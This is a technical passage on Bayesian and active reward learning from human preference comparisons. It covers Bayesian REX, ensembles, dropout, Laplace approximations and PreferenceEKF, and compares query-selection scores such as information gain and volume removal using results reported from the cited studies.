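The ranges are standard errors, and the active Gaussian process beat both alternatives on both measures at the 5% significance level. The accuracy gap is based on only 50 answers, five from each of ten people, so 0.74 against 0.62 means 37 correct predictions against 31. The ratings are more persuasive because they measure the behaviour itself. They also show why the choice of reward model matters. The linear model predicted answers as well as the randomly trained Gaussian process, but it produced clearly worse shots because it could only recommend extremes.

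This flexibility requires more computation. With 1,000 trajectories in the pool, the program took about 83 seconds to choose each query because it scored every possible pair. A variant for cases where only the best trajectory matters always includes the current favourite in the pair, and it took 0.12 seconds. The covariance matrix also has two rows per answered query, so 200 queries need a 400 × 400 matrix. Doubling the number of queries makes inverting the matrix take about eight times as much computation, which is why Bıyık and colleagues didn't go beyond 200. They also still needed a short list of features, and consider it unrealistic to feed in whole raw trajectories.

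### Bayesian REX: learn the features, then sample

A video game screen has thousands of pixels and no obvious list of features. A neural network can compute a reward from pixels, but sampling all of its weights would be very slow, because the program would have to run every frame of every recording through the network again for each proposed step. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), described in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

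The program first trains a network to compress each screen into 64 numbers. One training task is to predict which of two clips ranks higher. The others, which need no labels, are to predict the action taken between two screens, the time between them, and the next screen, and to reconstruct the current screen. These discourage overfitting to the few available preferences. Without the ranking task, the learned rewards led to a score of zero in the racing game Enduro.

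The program then freezes the network and treats the 64 numbers as the features of a linear reward. It sums each recording's features once and stores the totals, so computing the total rewards of 12 recordings under a proposed w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, however long the recordings are. Each Metropolis step adds random noise to w and rescales it to length 1. Drawing 100,000 samples with 66 comparisons, one for each pair among 12 recordings, took about five minutes on a laptop.

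Older Bayesian methods that learn from demonstrations must find the best behaviour for every proposed reward. Brown and colleagues estimate that this would take more than ten hours per sample in an Atari game. Where both approaches are feasible, learning from comparisons takes more recordings, but they can show poor behaviour. In 100 small grid worlds with four features, Bayesian REX learned from ranked random behaviour and the older method learned from the same number of optimal demonstrations. With two recordings, which provide one comparison, the average loss was 1.779 for Bayesian REX and 0.044 for the older method. With ten recordings, the losses were 0.019 and 0.020.

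Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, with 12 recordings of mediocre play per game. They ranked the recordings by true score, which they hid from the learner, so the rankings contained no human error. They then trained one policy on the posterior's average reward function and another on its most probable one. The table compares the two policies' scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to the same recordings.

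| Game | Best recording | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

All the learned policies beat the best recording. Averaging over the posterior more than tripled the score that the most probable reward achieved in Enduro, and it scored only slightly lower where the most probable reward did better. The results against T-REX are mixed, so scores alone are a weak reason to sample from the posterior.

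The sampled reward weights w can expose a policy that exploits the learned reward. For any policy, the program computes the average feature totals once, multiplies them by every sampled w, and takes the mean and 5th percentile of the resulting predicted rewards. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps and scores zero. Its mean predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that actually scored 2,587, so a program that used only the mean would have chosen the policy that does nothing. The 5th percentile of its predicted reward, however, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the other policy.

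The same check failed in Seaquest. The policy that does nothing had a mean predicted return of 2,472 and a 5th percentile of 843, compared with 56 and 25 for the best real player tested. At least 95% of the sampled reward functions overrated the idle policy, so their spread did not reveal the error. Adding one recording of the idle policy, ranked below the others, lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578.

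A cautious evaluation can also penalise a good policy. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 but had a 5th percentile of −370, probably because no recording came close to playing that well. The 12 rankings were also consistent with a reward for hitting only the lower bricks. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of this policy, ranked best, and one of the idle policy, ranked worst. This raised the good policy's 5th percentile to 289 and lowered the idle policy's from 1.0 to −13.5. Bayesian REX doesn't choose its own comparisons, and Brown and colleagues picked these two recordings by hand, but the result suggests that a well-chosen query can be very informative.

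The bounds hold only under three assumptions that Brown and colleagues state: the learned features are good, the random walk explores the posterior quickly, and the preferences are accurate. The first assumption is the hardest to check. Once the program has frozen the network, the posterior covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the features. If the network has discarded something the person cares about, more answers will narrow the posterior around the best weights for the wrong features, and the learned reward will still be wrong.

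## Approximating the distribution when the reward is a neural network

Bayesian REX samples only the weights of a network's last layer and treats all the others as known. A distribution over the whole network would cover thousands or millions of weights, and in practice a program can only approximate it.

### Why exact inference fails

A small reward network, with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has 5,377 weights. The Metropolis algorithm could in principle sample them all, but a random change to thousands of weights almost always makes the fit worse, so the program would have to take tiny steps. The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections produces different weights that compute the same reward, and networks that compute quite different rewards can fit a few dozen answers equally well.

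In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) measured how much computation accurate sampling takes. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior, so it can take much longer steps than a random walk. For standard image and text classification tasks, they spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. A reward network fitted to 60 comparisons would need far less computation, but the program would have to sample again after every answer.

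These runs let researchers compare methods that need less computation with something close to the true posterior. Most reward-learning programs use ensembles, whose predictions differed from those of the sampled posterior but were closer to them than the predictions of standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights. Izmailov and colleagues also warn that good benchmark scores don't prove that a method approximates the posterior accurately.

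### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of reward networks that the program trains separately on the answers. The program treats the answer to a query as known if the networks make similar predictions about it, and as uncertain otherwise. Christiano and colleagues used three networks.

1. For each network, draw a random sample of the answers with replacement, as large as the full set. Some answers appear more than once, and each network misses about 37% of them.
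2. Adjust each network's weights to raise the Bradley-Terry probability of the answers in its sample.
3. Put the networks' rewards on the same scale and average them. The policy trains on this average.
4. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see, predict each answer with all three networks, and show the person the pairs with the most varied predictions.

Shin and colleagues trained their networks from different random starts and found that this alone made them diverse enough.

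The 2017 experiments showed that the overall approach works on hard tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, policies trained on the learned reward nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies improved substantially on most of the seven Atari games, though the Q*bert policy never got past the first level. With 900 comparisons and in less than an hour, Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

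Because these results don't isolate the effect of choosing the queries, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with random queries and computer-generated answers. In some tasks, their selection rule, which they call a "crude approximation" to choosing queries by their expected value, performed worse than random selection.

They also tested collecting every comparison at the start of training, which matters for anyone who uses a fixed pool. In this test, the networks learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies never ended. The clips came from an untrained policy, so they probably showed little of how it played later.

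### Why a few networks make a crude posterior

The number of networks limits what an ensemble can represent. Suppose that, for some pair, reward functions with 10% of the posterior probability give B the higher reward and the rest give A the higher reward. Even if five networks were independent draws from the posterior, all five would rank A higher 59% of the time, and the ensemble would show no disagreement about which is better. The probability of this is 48% with seven networks and 0.003% with 100.

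The networks in an ensemble aren't independent draws from the posterior. If the reward is linear and the training objective penalises large weights, the objective has a single minimum, so training reaches the same weights from every random start. The ensemble then shows no disagreement even after two answers, when the posterior is still wide. Training each member on a resampled set of answers restores some of the spread. Neural networks end up with different weights, but how far apart they are depends on the starting weights and the training procedure as well as on the answers. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, notes that an ensemble also gives no estimate of the uncertainty around each solution it finds.

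The networks in an ensemble can also all be wrong in the same way. Suppose that in every answered comparison, the person preferred the faster robot, which also kept further from the furniture. Either feature explains the answers, but if speed is easier to learn, all five networks may attribute the reward to speed. In a new pair where the faster robot scrapes past a chair, they would all favour it, and because they agree, the program wouldn't ask the person about that pair. A full posterior would still include reward functions that value clearance, so it would show that the answer is uncertain. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would probably make the same mistake.

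According to *Flowing with Confidence* (2026), an ensemble's memory use grows in proportion to the number of networks. Training time does too, unless the program can train them in parallel. Active learning repeats this training after each answer or batch of answers.

### Dropout

Dropout needs only one network. During training, the program switches off a random set of units on each pass, originally to reduce overfitting. To estimate uncertainty, it also does this when making predictions. It runs both segments of a pair through the network with one set of units off, records which segment has the higher total reward, and repeats this with other sets. Each set acts as one sampled reward function, so the same units must be off for both segments in a comparison. Shin and colleagues apply dropout only to the last layer.

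This takes little more computation than training a single network, but the spread may have little to do with how much the network has learned from the answers. Suppose dropout turns off each unit in the last layer 30% of the time and scales up the remaining units to compensate, and the network predicts that A beats B by 2. The standard deviation of the predicted difference is 0.93 if two units contribute 1 each, and 0.41 if ten units contribute 0.2 each. The prediction is the same in both cases, and the formula for the spread does not include the number of answers. With a fixed dropout rate, a network that fits 10 answers and one that fits 10,000 can therefore look equally uncertain.

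A program can also combine the two methods. In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022), ensembles of networks with dropout or similar random changes came closer to the sampled posterior than plain ensembles did in several tests on synthetic data and images. But more elaborate members don't always help. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles whose members were themselves approximate posteriors. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones did as well or better on familiar data. The more elaborate ones did better on unfamiliar data.

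### Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling

The Laplace approximation, described earlier for Gaussian processes, also works for neural networks. The program trains one network to a peak of the posterior, fits a Gaussian around that peak, and can then sample as many networks from it as needed.

For the network with 5,377 weights, the covariance matrix has almost 29 million entries. For a network with a million weights, it would have 10^12 entries and take up about four terabytes at four bytes per entry, so larger networks need further approximations. The Gaussian also describes the distribution only around the one peak that training reached. Because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, samples from the Gaussian can predict badly even if the curvature at the peak is exact.

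A common shortcut is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The reward is then linear in the outputs of the layer before it, and with b = 1 the curvature matrix, whose inverse is the covariance, is

λI + Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ,

where λ is the strength of the prior, I is the identity matrix, ψ is the difference in those outputs between the two segments of an answered query, and p is the predicted probability that the person picks A. A query with p = 50% adds 0.25ψψᵀ, and one with p = 95% adds only 0.05ψψᵀ. Each new answer changes the weights and so every p, which is why *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that active learning has to recompute the whole sum.

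The program can also avoid the Gaussian assumption by sampling the last-layer weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, as Bayesian REX does. Either way, the distribution covers only 65 of the 5,377 weights in the example and leaves out uncertainty about the features. Using only the last layer can still be good enough for choosing queries. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) found that selecting comparisons with information from the last layer alone gave strong and stable results for language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also treats the final-layer weights as random to represent the model's own uncertainty.

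### PreferenceEKF: a small space of networks

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which lets weights in every layer vary, but only along a limited number of directions. The method relies on evidence that a network usually has many more weights than a task requires, so good solutions exist within a much smaller space.

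1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps, and save the weights after each step.
2. Discard the first 20 sets of weights and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find 200 directions that describe how the weights moved during training. These become the columns of a matrix A.
4. Write every candidate network as θ = θ* + Az, where θ* is the final set of trained weights and z is a list of 200 numbers.
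5. Start with a Gaussian distribution over z, with mean zero and a variance of 0.07 for each number.
6. Draw 100 values of z, convert each into a full network with the formula in step 4, and use the 100 networks to score the pool.
7. Ask the best query, update the Gaussian over z with the answer, and return to step 6.

The covariance matrix of z has 40,000 entries, whereas one for all the weights would have 29 million. The program treats the weights as known exactly in every direction outside the subspace. If the eight initial comparisons hardly involve clearance, training may not move the weights in the directions that represent it, and the subspace may omit those directions.

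The program can also choose the directions at random, which needs no initial answers. In a test on one task, the directions from training worked well in small subspaces, but random ones did as well or better as the number of directions grew. Training with Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, gave poor results. Zhou and Bıyık suspect that its path through the space of weights varies too little.

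### The Kalman update

A *Kalman filter* keeps a Gaussian estimate of an unknown quantity and corrects it with each noisy measurement. In PreferenceEKF, the unknown quantity is z and the measurement is the person's answer. The ordinary filter only works if the measurement depends linearly on the unknown quantity. The *extended* Kalman filter (EKF) therefore replaces the curve of the Bradley-Terry model with its tangent line at the current estimate.

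Let μ and Σ be the current mean and covariance of z. Let p be the predicted probability of A at μ, and let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise. With b = 1, the slope of the line is

H = p(1 − p) × (gradient of R(A) − gradient of R(B)),

where the gradients show how the two total rewards change with z. The program first adds 0.0001 to each variance, so that the filter never becomes completely certain. It then computes

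S = HΣHᵀ + V,
K = ΣHᵀ / S,
new μ = μ + K(y − p),
new Σ = Σ − KSKᵀ,

where V = 0.07 is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer. The mean moves in proportion to the surprise, y − p, and the variance falls in the directions that the query tested. The update uses only the latest answer, because μ and Σ already summarise the earlier ones.

Suppose z is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and A's reward lead over B is 2z. Then p is 50% and H is 0.5. If the person picks A, S is 0.32 and K is 1.56, so the mean rises to 0.78 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.47. The exact Bayesian posterior has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so the filter becomes much too confident.

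The straight line causes part of the problem, so PreferenceEKF draws a new line at the updated estimate and recomputes the update, five times per answer. In the example, this gives a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The repetition matters even more when the answer is surprising. If the filter had predicted A with only 1% probability and the person picked A, one pass would move the mean by 0.28, while five would move it by 1.55, close to the 1.60 needed to reach the peak of the exact posterior.

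The remaining overconfidence comes from V, which Zhou and Bıyık set to 0.07 to allow for mistaken labels. An answer with a predicted probability of 50% has a variance of 0.25. They found that the results were sensitive to all the noise settings. With a large initial variance and a small V, predictions improved over the first few answers and then got steadily worse. Someone with only 60 real answers would have few to spare for tuning these settings.

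### Tests against four rival methods

Zhou and Bıyık compared PreferenceEKF with a five-network ensemble, dropout, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling on 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. The tasks include simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and navigation through mazes. Each method started with eight answers and could make up to 60 queries, chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments. A computer generated the answers from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry model, so about 5–15% were mistakes. All methods selected queries by information gain, and each experiment ran with 12 random seeds.

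Zhou and Bıyık measured success by the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out answers, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. A model that always predicts 50% scores −0.69, and a perfect one scores 0. They summarised each run by the normalised area under the curve of this score, which reflects both how quickly the model learned and how well it predicted at the end.

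| Method | Gain from active over random queries | Lead of active PreferenceEKF over this method's active version |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of its rivals and matched last-layer sampling. But Zhou and Bıyık conclude that it performed only about as well with active queries as with random ones. The differences in the table imply that PreferenceEKF with random queries beat the ensemble with active queries by about 0.04. In this experiment, how the program represented and updated the reward mattered more than how it chose queries.

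PreferenceEKF already had part of its lead before the first chosen query. After the eight initial answers, it often predicted much better than the other methods, perhaps because they had overfitted those answers.

PreferenceEKF was also much faster. Its active version took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the ensemble's time, while Laplace took 355 minutes and last-layer sampling took 780. The last-layer sampler ran 520 iterations after every answer, or 31,200 over the whole budget. Unlike PreferenceEKF, the other methods also reprocessed all earlier answers after each new one. Zhou and Bıyık acknowledge that this setup favoured their method, so they also limited the other methods to the same amount of computation per update. Under that limit, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to fit the answers, while last-layer sampling still did well but remained slower.

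The ensemble had only five networks, whereas the other methods used 100 samples. When every method used five, PreferenceEKF still had the best log-likelihood. A smaller experiment, with three seeds, varied the number of networks or samples. Increasing it from five to 100 changed the ensemble's final log-likelihood from −0.52 to −0.31, PreferenceEKF's from −0.22 to −0.26, and dropout's from −0.77 to −0.72. Both dropout results were worse than always predicting 50%.

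### Other selection rules and real people's answers

Active learning was most reliable with information gain, the only selection rule under which all five methods did at least as well with active queries as with random ones. When Zhou and Bıyık instead chose queries by disagreement, or chose those with the least certain predicted answer, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling still predicted best overall, but neither did better with active queries than with random ones. With disagreement, active PreferenceEKF did especially badly on one pen task and one maze task.

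Zhou and Bıyık also tested all five methods on crowd workers' preferences for the same 12 tasks. None predicted the answers well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Bıyık suggest that the workers had different preferences, which PreferenceEKF can't capture because its Gaussian has only one peak. But a posterior with several peaks wouldn't be enough, because each reward function in it would still have to explain everyone's answers. The ensemble and last-layer sampling also failed, although neither assumes a single Gaussian.

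The method also worked with recordings from real robot arms, although the labels were still automatic and always favoured a successful attempt over a failed one. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling did best on the three tasks. For camera images, Zhou and Bıyık trained a large image network on 150 initial comparisons, froze it, and applied the filter only to the small network on top. PreferenceEKF then did about as well as the ensemble. Most of the other experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units. Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

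Better predictions also didn't lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Bıyık trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods produced policies of similar quality, as good as or slightly worse than those trained on the true reward.

### Calibration and useful questions

A model is *well calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 75% of the predictions it makes with 75% confidence are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A bin with 75% average confidence and 65% accuracy has a gap of ten percentage points. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer, coded as 0 or 1, so it penalises predictions near 50% as well as poor calibration.

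On one walking task, with three seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the active ensemble. These results help in judging how far to trust the model's predictions, but they don't show that it can choose good queries.

If the program shows the two options in random order, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't rank queries. A more informative model can have the same problem. It might predict 50% for a pair because every plausible reward function rates the two options equally, in which case the answer would provide no information. It might also predict 50% because half of the plausible reward functions give A a 95% probability of being chosen and the other half give B the same probability, in which case the answer would rule out most of one group. Calibration error and the Brier score don't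 distinguish these cases, because both compare each prediction with a single answer.

Asking the same question twice distinguishes the two cases. If every reward function rates the options equally, the chance of a second A after a first A is still 50%. If the reward functions fall into two opposed groups, it rises to 90.5%. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the general point that a *joint* prediction, which covers several answers at once, can distinguish real ambiguity from a lack of data, while separate predictions can't. Its method adds a small extra network to an existing one. On a large image-recognition benchmark, this hardly changed the separate predictions but greatly improved the joint ones. The combined network's joint predictions beat those of a 100-member ensemble, even though it had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members.

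*Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (2022) cites earlier evidence that performance in one form of active learning correlates with the quality of joint predictions. It suggests testing this by letting the learner pick the same item more than once. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends ranking queries by epistemic uncertainty alone but judging predictions by total uncertainty, which includes noise.

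Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared 14 uncertainty methods on image data. They found that the methods ranked differently in active learning than in a test of how well each method identified its own avoidable errors. They attribute this to the fact that a learner choosing a query needs to know how much the answer would improve its predictions everywhere, while the other test concerns the error on one input.

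The results for PreferenceEKF fit this pattern. Across the 12 tasks, the method that was best calibrated on the walking task gained almost nothing from choosing its queries, and the ensemble gained the most. But the ensemble had more room to improve, because its predictions with random queries were much worse.

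## Scoring a query by how much its answer should teach

To compute an acquisition function, the program draws M reward functions from the posterior, or uses the M networks of an ensemble. For each query, it calculates p_m, the probability that a person with the mth reward function would pick option A. The average of these probabilities, p̄, is the program's predicted probability that the answer will be A. The four best-known scores need only these M reward functions and their predictions, but they can rank the same queries very differently.

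### Four scores

*Answer entropy* measures how unpredictable the answer is:

h(p̄) = −p̄ log2(p̄) − (1 − p̄) log2(1 − p̄).

It equals 1 bit if p̄ is 50%, and 0 if the program is certain of the answer.

*Disagreement* treats the sampled reward functions as a committee. Each one counts as a vote for the option with the higher total reward under that function. If a fraction v of the votes goes to A, the score is

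v(1 − v),

which peaks at 0.25 when the votes split evenly.

*Volume removal* is the score that Sadigh and colleagues introduced for learning rewards in simulated driving. Their program approached the right reward function faster than programs that didn't select their queries or didn't construct them. The score treats the distribution over weights as a volume, which is 1 before the answer. An answer multiplies each candidate's share by the probability of that answer, so the total shrinks until the program rescales it. If the person picks A, the total falls to p̄, a loss of 1 − p̄. If the person picks B, the loss is p̄. In the form given by Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the score is the smaller of the two losses,

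min(1 − p̄, p̄),

which the query removes whatever the person answers.

*Information gain* is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward function. The program can estimate it as

h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(p_m).

The first term is the entropy of the answer. The second is the average entropy the answer would still have if the reward function were known, so it measures the noise in the answer.

Once the program has the M predictions, all four scores take little computation. With M independent samples, the estimate of information gain is too low by a fraction of roughly 1/M, which is 20% for five samples and 1% for 100. This bias affects all queries about equally, so it matters less for the ranking than the random error of a small sample.

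### The running example

The table scores the three queries of the running example, using the three candidate weight vectors, each with probability one third, as the sample.

| Query (difference in speed, clearance) | Chance of A under (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) | p̄ | Answer entropy (bits) | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (2, −2) | 88.1%, 11.9%, 73.1% | 57.7% | 0.983 | 2/9 | 0.423 | 0.351 |
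| 2: (0.1, −0.1) | 52.5%, 47.5%, 51.2% | 50.4% | 1.000 | 2/9 | 0.496 | 0.001 |
| 3: (3, 3) | 95.3%, 95.3%, 98.9% | 96.5% | 0.220 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

Query 1 is the most useful. If the person picks A, the candidates' probabilities become 50.9%, 6.9% and 42.2%. The same answer to query 2 would barely change them, giving 34.7%, 31.4% and 33.9%. Yet answer entropy and volume removal are both higher for query 2, and disagreement is the same for both.

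The answer to query 2 is hard to predict, even knowing the person's weights, because the two crossings are nearly the same. Of its 1.000 bits of answer entropy, 0.999 are noise, compared with 0.631 of 0.983 bits for query 1. Information gain is the only one of the four scores that subtracts this expected noise.

For queries with two options, answer entropy and volume removal always give the same ranking. Both depend only on p̄ and rise as p̄ approaches 50%, so neither can distinguish a query on which the candidates disagree from one that nobody could answer reliably.

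A different problem with disagreement is that it ignores the size of the difference ψ. With a linear reward, a candidate's vote depends only on the sign of w · ψ. The differences (2, −2) and (0.1, −0.1) point in the same direction, so these queries get the same votes from any set of candidates, however large.

A simple fix is to use the variance of the probabilities p_m instead of the variance of the votes, much as Christiano and colleagues did when they chose the pairs with the most varied predictions. The variances for queries 1, 2 and 3 are 0.109, 0.0005 and 0.0003, so query 1 comes first. Query 3 now comes last, although it has a higher information gain than query 2. When the predictions vary little, information gain is approximately the variance divided by 2 ln(2) p̄(1 − p̄), so the same variance gives a higher information gain when the answer is nearly certain. In query 3, moving from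 (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) makes answer B about four times less likely, so a B would be strong evidence.

If people never made mistakes, every p_m would be 0 or 1, p̄ would equal v, and all four scores would rank the pool in the same order. The choice between them matters because answers are noisy, and information gain therefore also depends on the noise model. If b were set to 20 instead of 1, query 2 would have the predictions that the table gives for query 1, and its information gain would be 0.351 bits. But a person whose real consistency is b = 1 would still answer query 2 almost at random.

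### Why information gain is cheap to compute

Calculating information gain directly from its definition is much slower. In the running example, the entropy of the three candidates is 1.58 bits before query 1. It falls to 1.29 bits if the person picks A and to 1.16 if the person picks B. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 1.23 bits, so the information gain is 0.35 bits. To score a pool of 150,000 pairs this way, the program would have to compute 300,000 posteriors. With continuous weights, it would also have to estimate the entropy of each posterior, which is difficult from samples.

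Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by exploiting a symmetry. The information that the answer carries about the reward function equals the information that the reward function carries about the answer:

H(w) − average of H(w given Y) = H(Y) − average of H(Y given w),

where Y is the answer and H is entropy. The right-hand side needs only the current posterior and the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. They named the method *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD, because it looks for queries on which individual reward functions make confident but conflicting predictions. The vote variance that this literature calls disagreement is a different score.

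For a Gaussian process reward with the probit model, the program doesn't even need samples. Suppose the reward difference between A and B has mean μ and variance σ² under the posterior, in units that make the noise variance 1. Then the information gain is approximately

h(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))) − C/√(σ² + C²) × exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + C²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C = √(π ln(2)/2), about 1.04. If μ is 0, the predicted answer is always 50%, but the information gain still depends on σ. It is 0 bits at σ = 0, 0.28 at σ = 1 and 0.67 at σ = 3. Answer entropy would be 1 bit in all three cases.

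The formula itself is very accurate, but any error in the Gaussian posterior also affects the score. On a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the queries selected under different approximations of the posterior with the best query according to extensive sampling. The query selected with expectation propagation provided about 7.5% less information than the best one, and the query selected with the faster Laplace approximation provided about 42% less. This is one dataset and a classification task, but it suggests that a poor posterior can remove much of the benefit of a good score.

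They then tested BALD on fixed pools, using three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets and three sets of preferences made from regression data. They compared it with methods including random selection, answer entropy, committee votes, and methods that estimate how much each label would reduce future errors. BALD was the best or among the best on every dataset. In the classification tests, the other methods needed more labels on average to come within 2.5% of the accuracy achieved with the whole pool. The closest method needed a median of 1.4 more labels, but it took far more computation and used the test items in advance.

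The effect of noise is clearest in the artificial data, where one dataset had a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the two classes. Answer entropy performed badly there because the labels of those points always remain unpredictable, and committee votes failed for a similar reason. On many of the real datasets, answer entropy did as well as BALD, and Houlsby and colleagues take this as a sign that those labels contained little noise. Human preferences between similar trajectories are probably noisier. Information gain was also the most reliable selection rule in the PreferenceEKF experiments.

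BALD sometimes chose poor queries at the start, when the model had little data and could overfit it. Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing the first few queries at random.

### A question with two identical options

The preference for near-identical pairs has an extreme case. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that no query scores higher on volume removal than one whose options are exactly the same. They use the expected loss instead of the smaller one. With K options and average predicted probabilities p̄1 to p̄K, it is

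1 − (p̄1² + … + p̄K²).

The proof has three steps.

1. The K probabilities add up to one.
2. The squares of K non-negative numbers that add up to one have a sum of at least 1/K, so the score can't exceed 1 − 1/K.
3. If all the options are identical, each has probability 1/K under every reward function, and the score reaches that limit.

For two options, the highest possible score is 0.5. Query 2 of the running example scores 0.49997, query 1 scores 0.488, and a pair of identical crossings scores exactly 0.5. A useful query can match the identical pair's score if its average prediction is exactly 50%, but it can never score higher. Under information gain, identical options score zero, the lowest possible value.

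Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's success in earlier experiments to imperfect optimisation. A program that constructs queries searches a complicated space of trajectories and usually stops at a local peak, which may be a much better question than the global one. A program that scores every pair in a fixed pool always finds the highest-scoring pair, even if it is a bad question. The designer can remove exact duplicates from the pool, but pairs like query 2 would remain.

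The result also depends on the model of how people answer. Under the clipped exponentials described earlier, which Bıyık and Sadigh also use for sampling, each answer to an identical pair gets a value of 1. The two values sum to 2, not 1, so the first step of the proof fails and the identical pair removes no volume. If the program also used the clipped functions to score queries, the smaller loss would be 0.288 for query 1, 0.032 for query 2 and 0 for query 3, and volume removal would select the right query. The failure occurs when the probabilities are properly normalised, as they are in the version of volume removal that Bıyık and colleagues define and test.

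### How easy the questions felt

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a robot that must learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1 divides the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference. A person would be less likely to answer wrongly if the two speeds were clearly different. Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer, so it favours easier questions without an extra term for difficulty.

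The two scores were compared on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car (Driver), a robot that throws objects into baskets (Tosser) and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles (Fetch). For each task, the program chose from 500,000 random pairs and learned from 100 simulated people with different reward weights. It learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. The table gives the average number of wrong answers per simulated person.

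| Task | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain, with "About Equal" | Volume removal, with "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In the last two columns, people could also answer "About Equal". The model lowers P(A) and P(B) so that the three probabilities sum to 1, and gives "About Equal" a probability of (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B), where δ is the smallest difference a person notices. With δ = 1, a person who sees identical options says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. Because these three probabilities are unequal, an identical pair no longer maximises volume removal. The extra option improved volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

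Volume removal produced harder questions than necessary. Information gain's questions were easy mainly compared with those from volume removal, since they led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection did. Random pairs of trajectories are often very different, so they are often easy to compare, though they may not be informative.

Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people on Driver and Tosser and 12 on a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, to help them answer consistently. For each task, they then answered 30 questions in shuffled order, 15 from each score, without knowing which score had produced which question. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the options apart.

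People found the questions chosen by information gain easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, and the difference between the two scores was statistically significant on Driver and Tosser. On those two tasks, participants watched the best trajectory according to each learned reward and significantly preferred the one learned with information gain. They didn't make this comparison on Fetch because computing the best trajectory would have taken too long. The study shows that information gain beats volume removal with real people, but it had no random queries, so it doesn't show whether careful selection beats random choice.

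### Scoring queries with a distribution over policies

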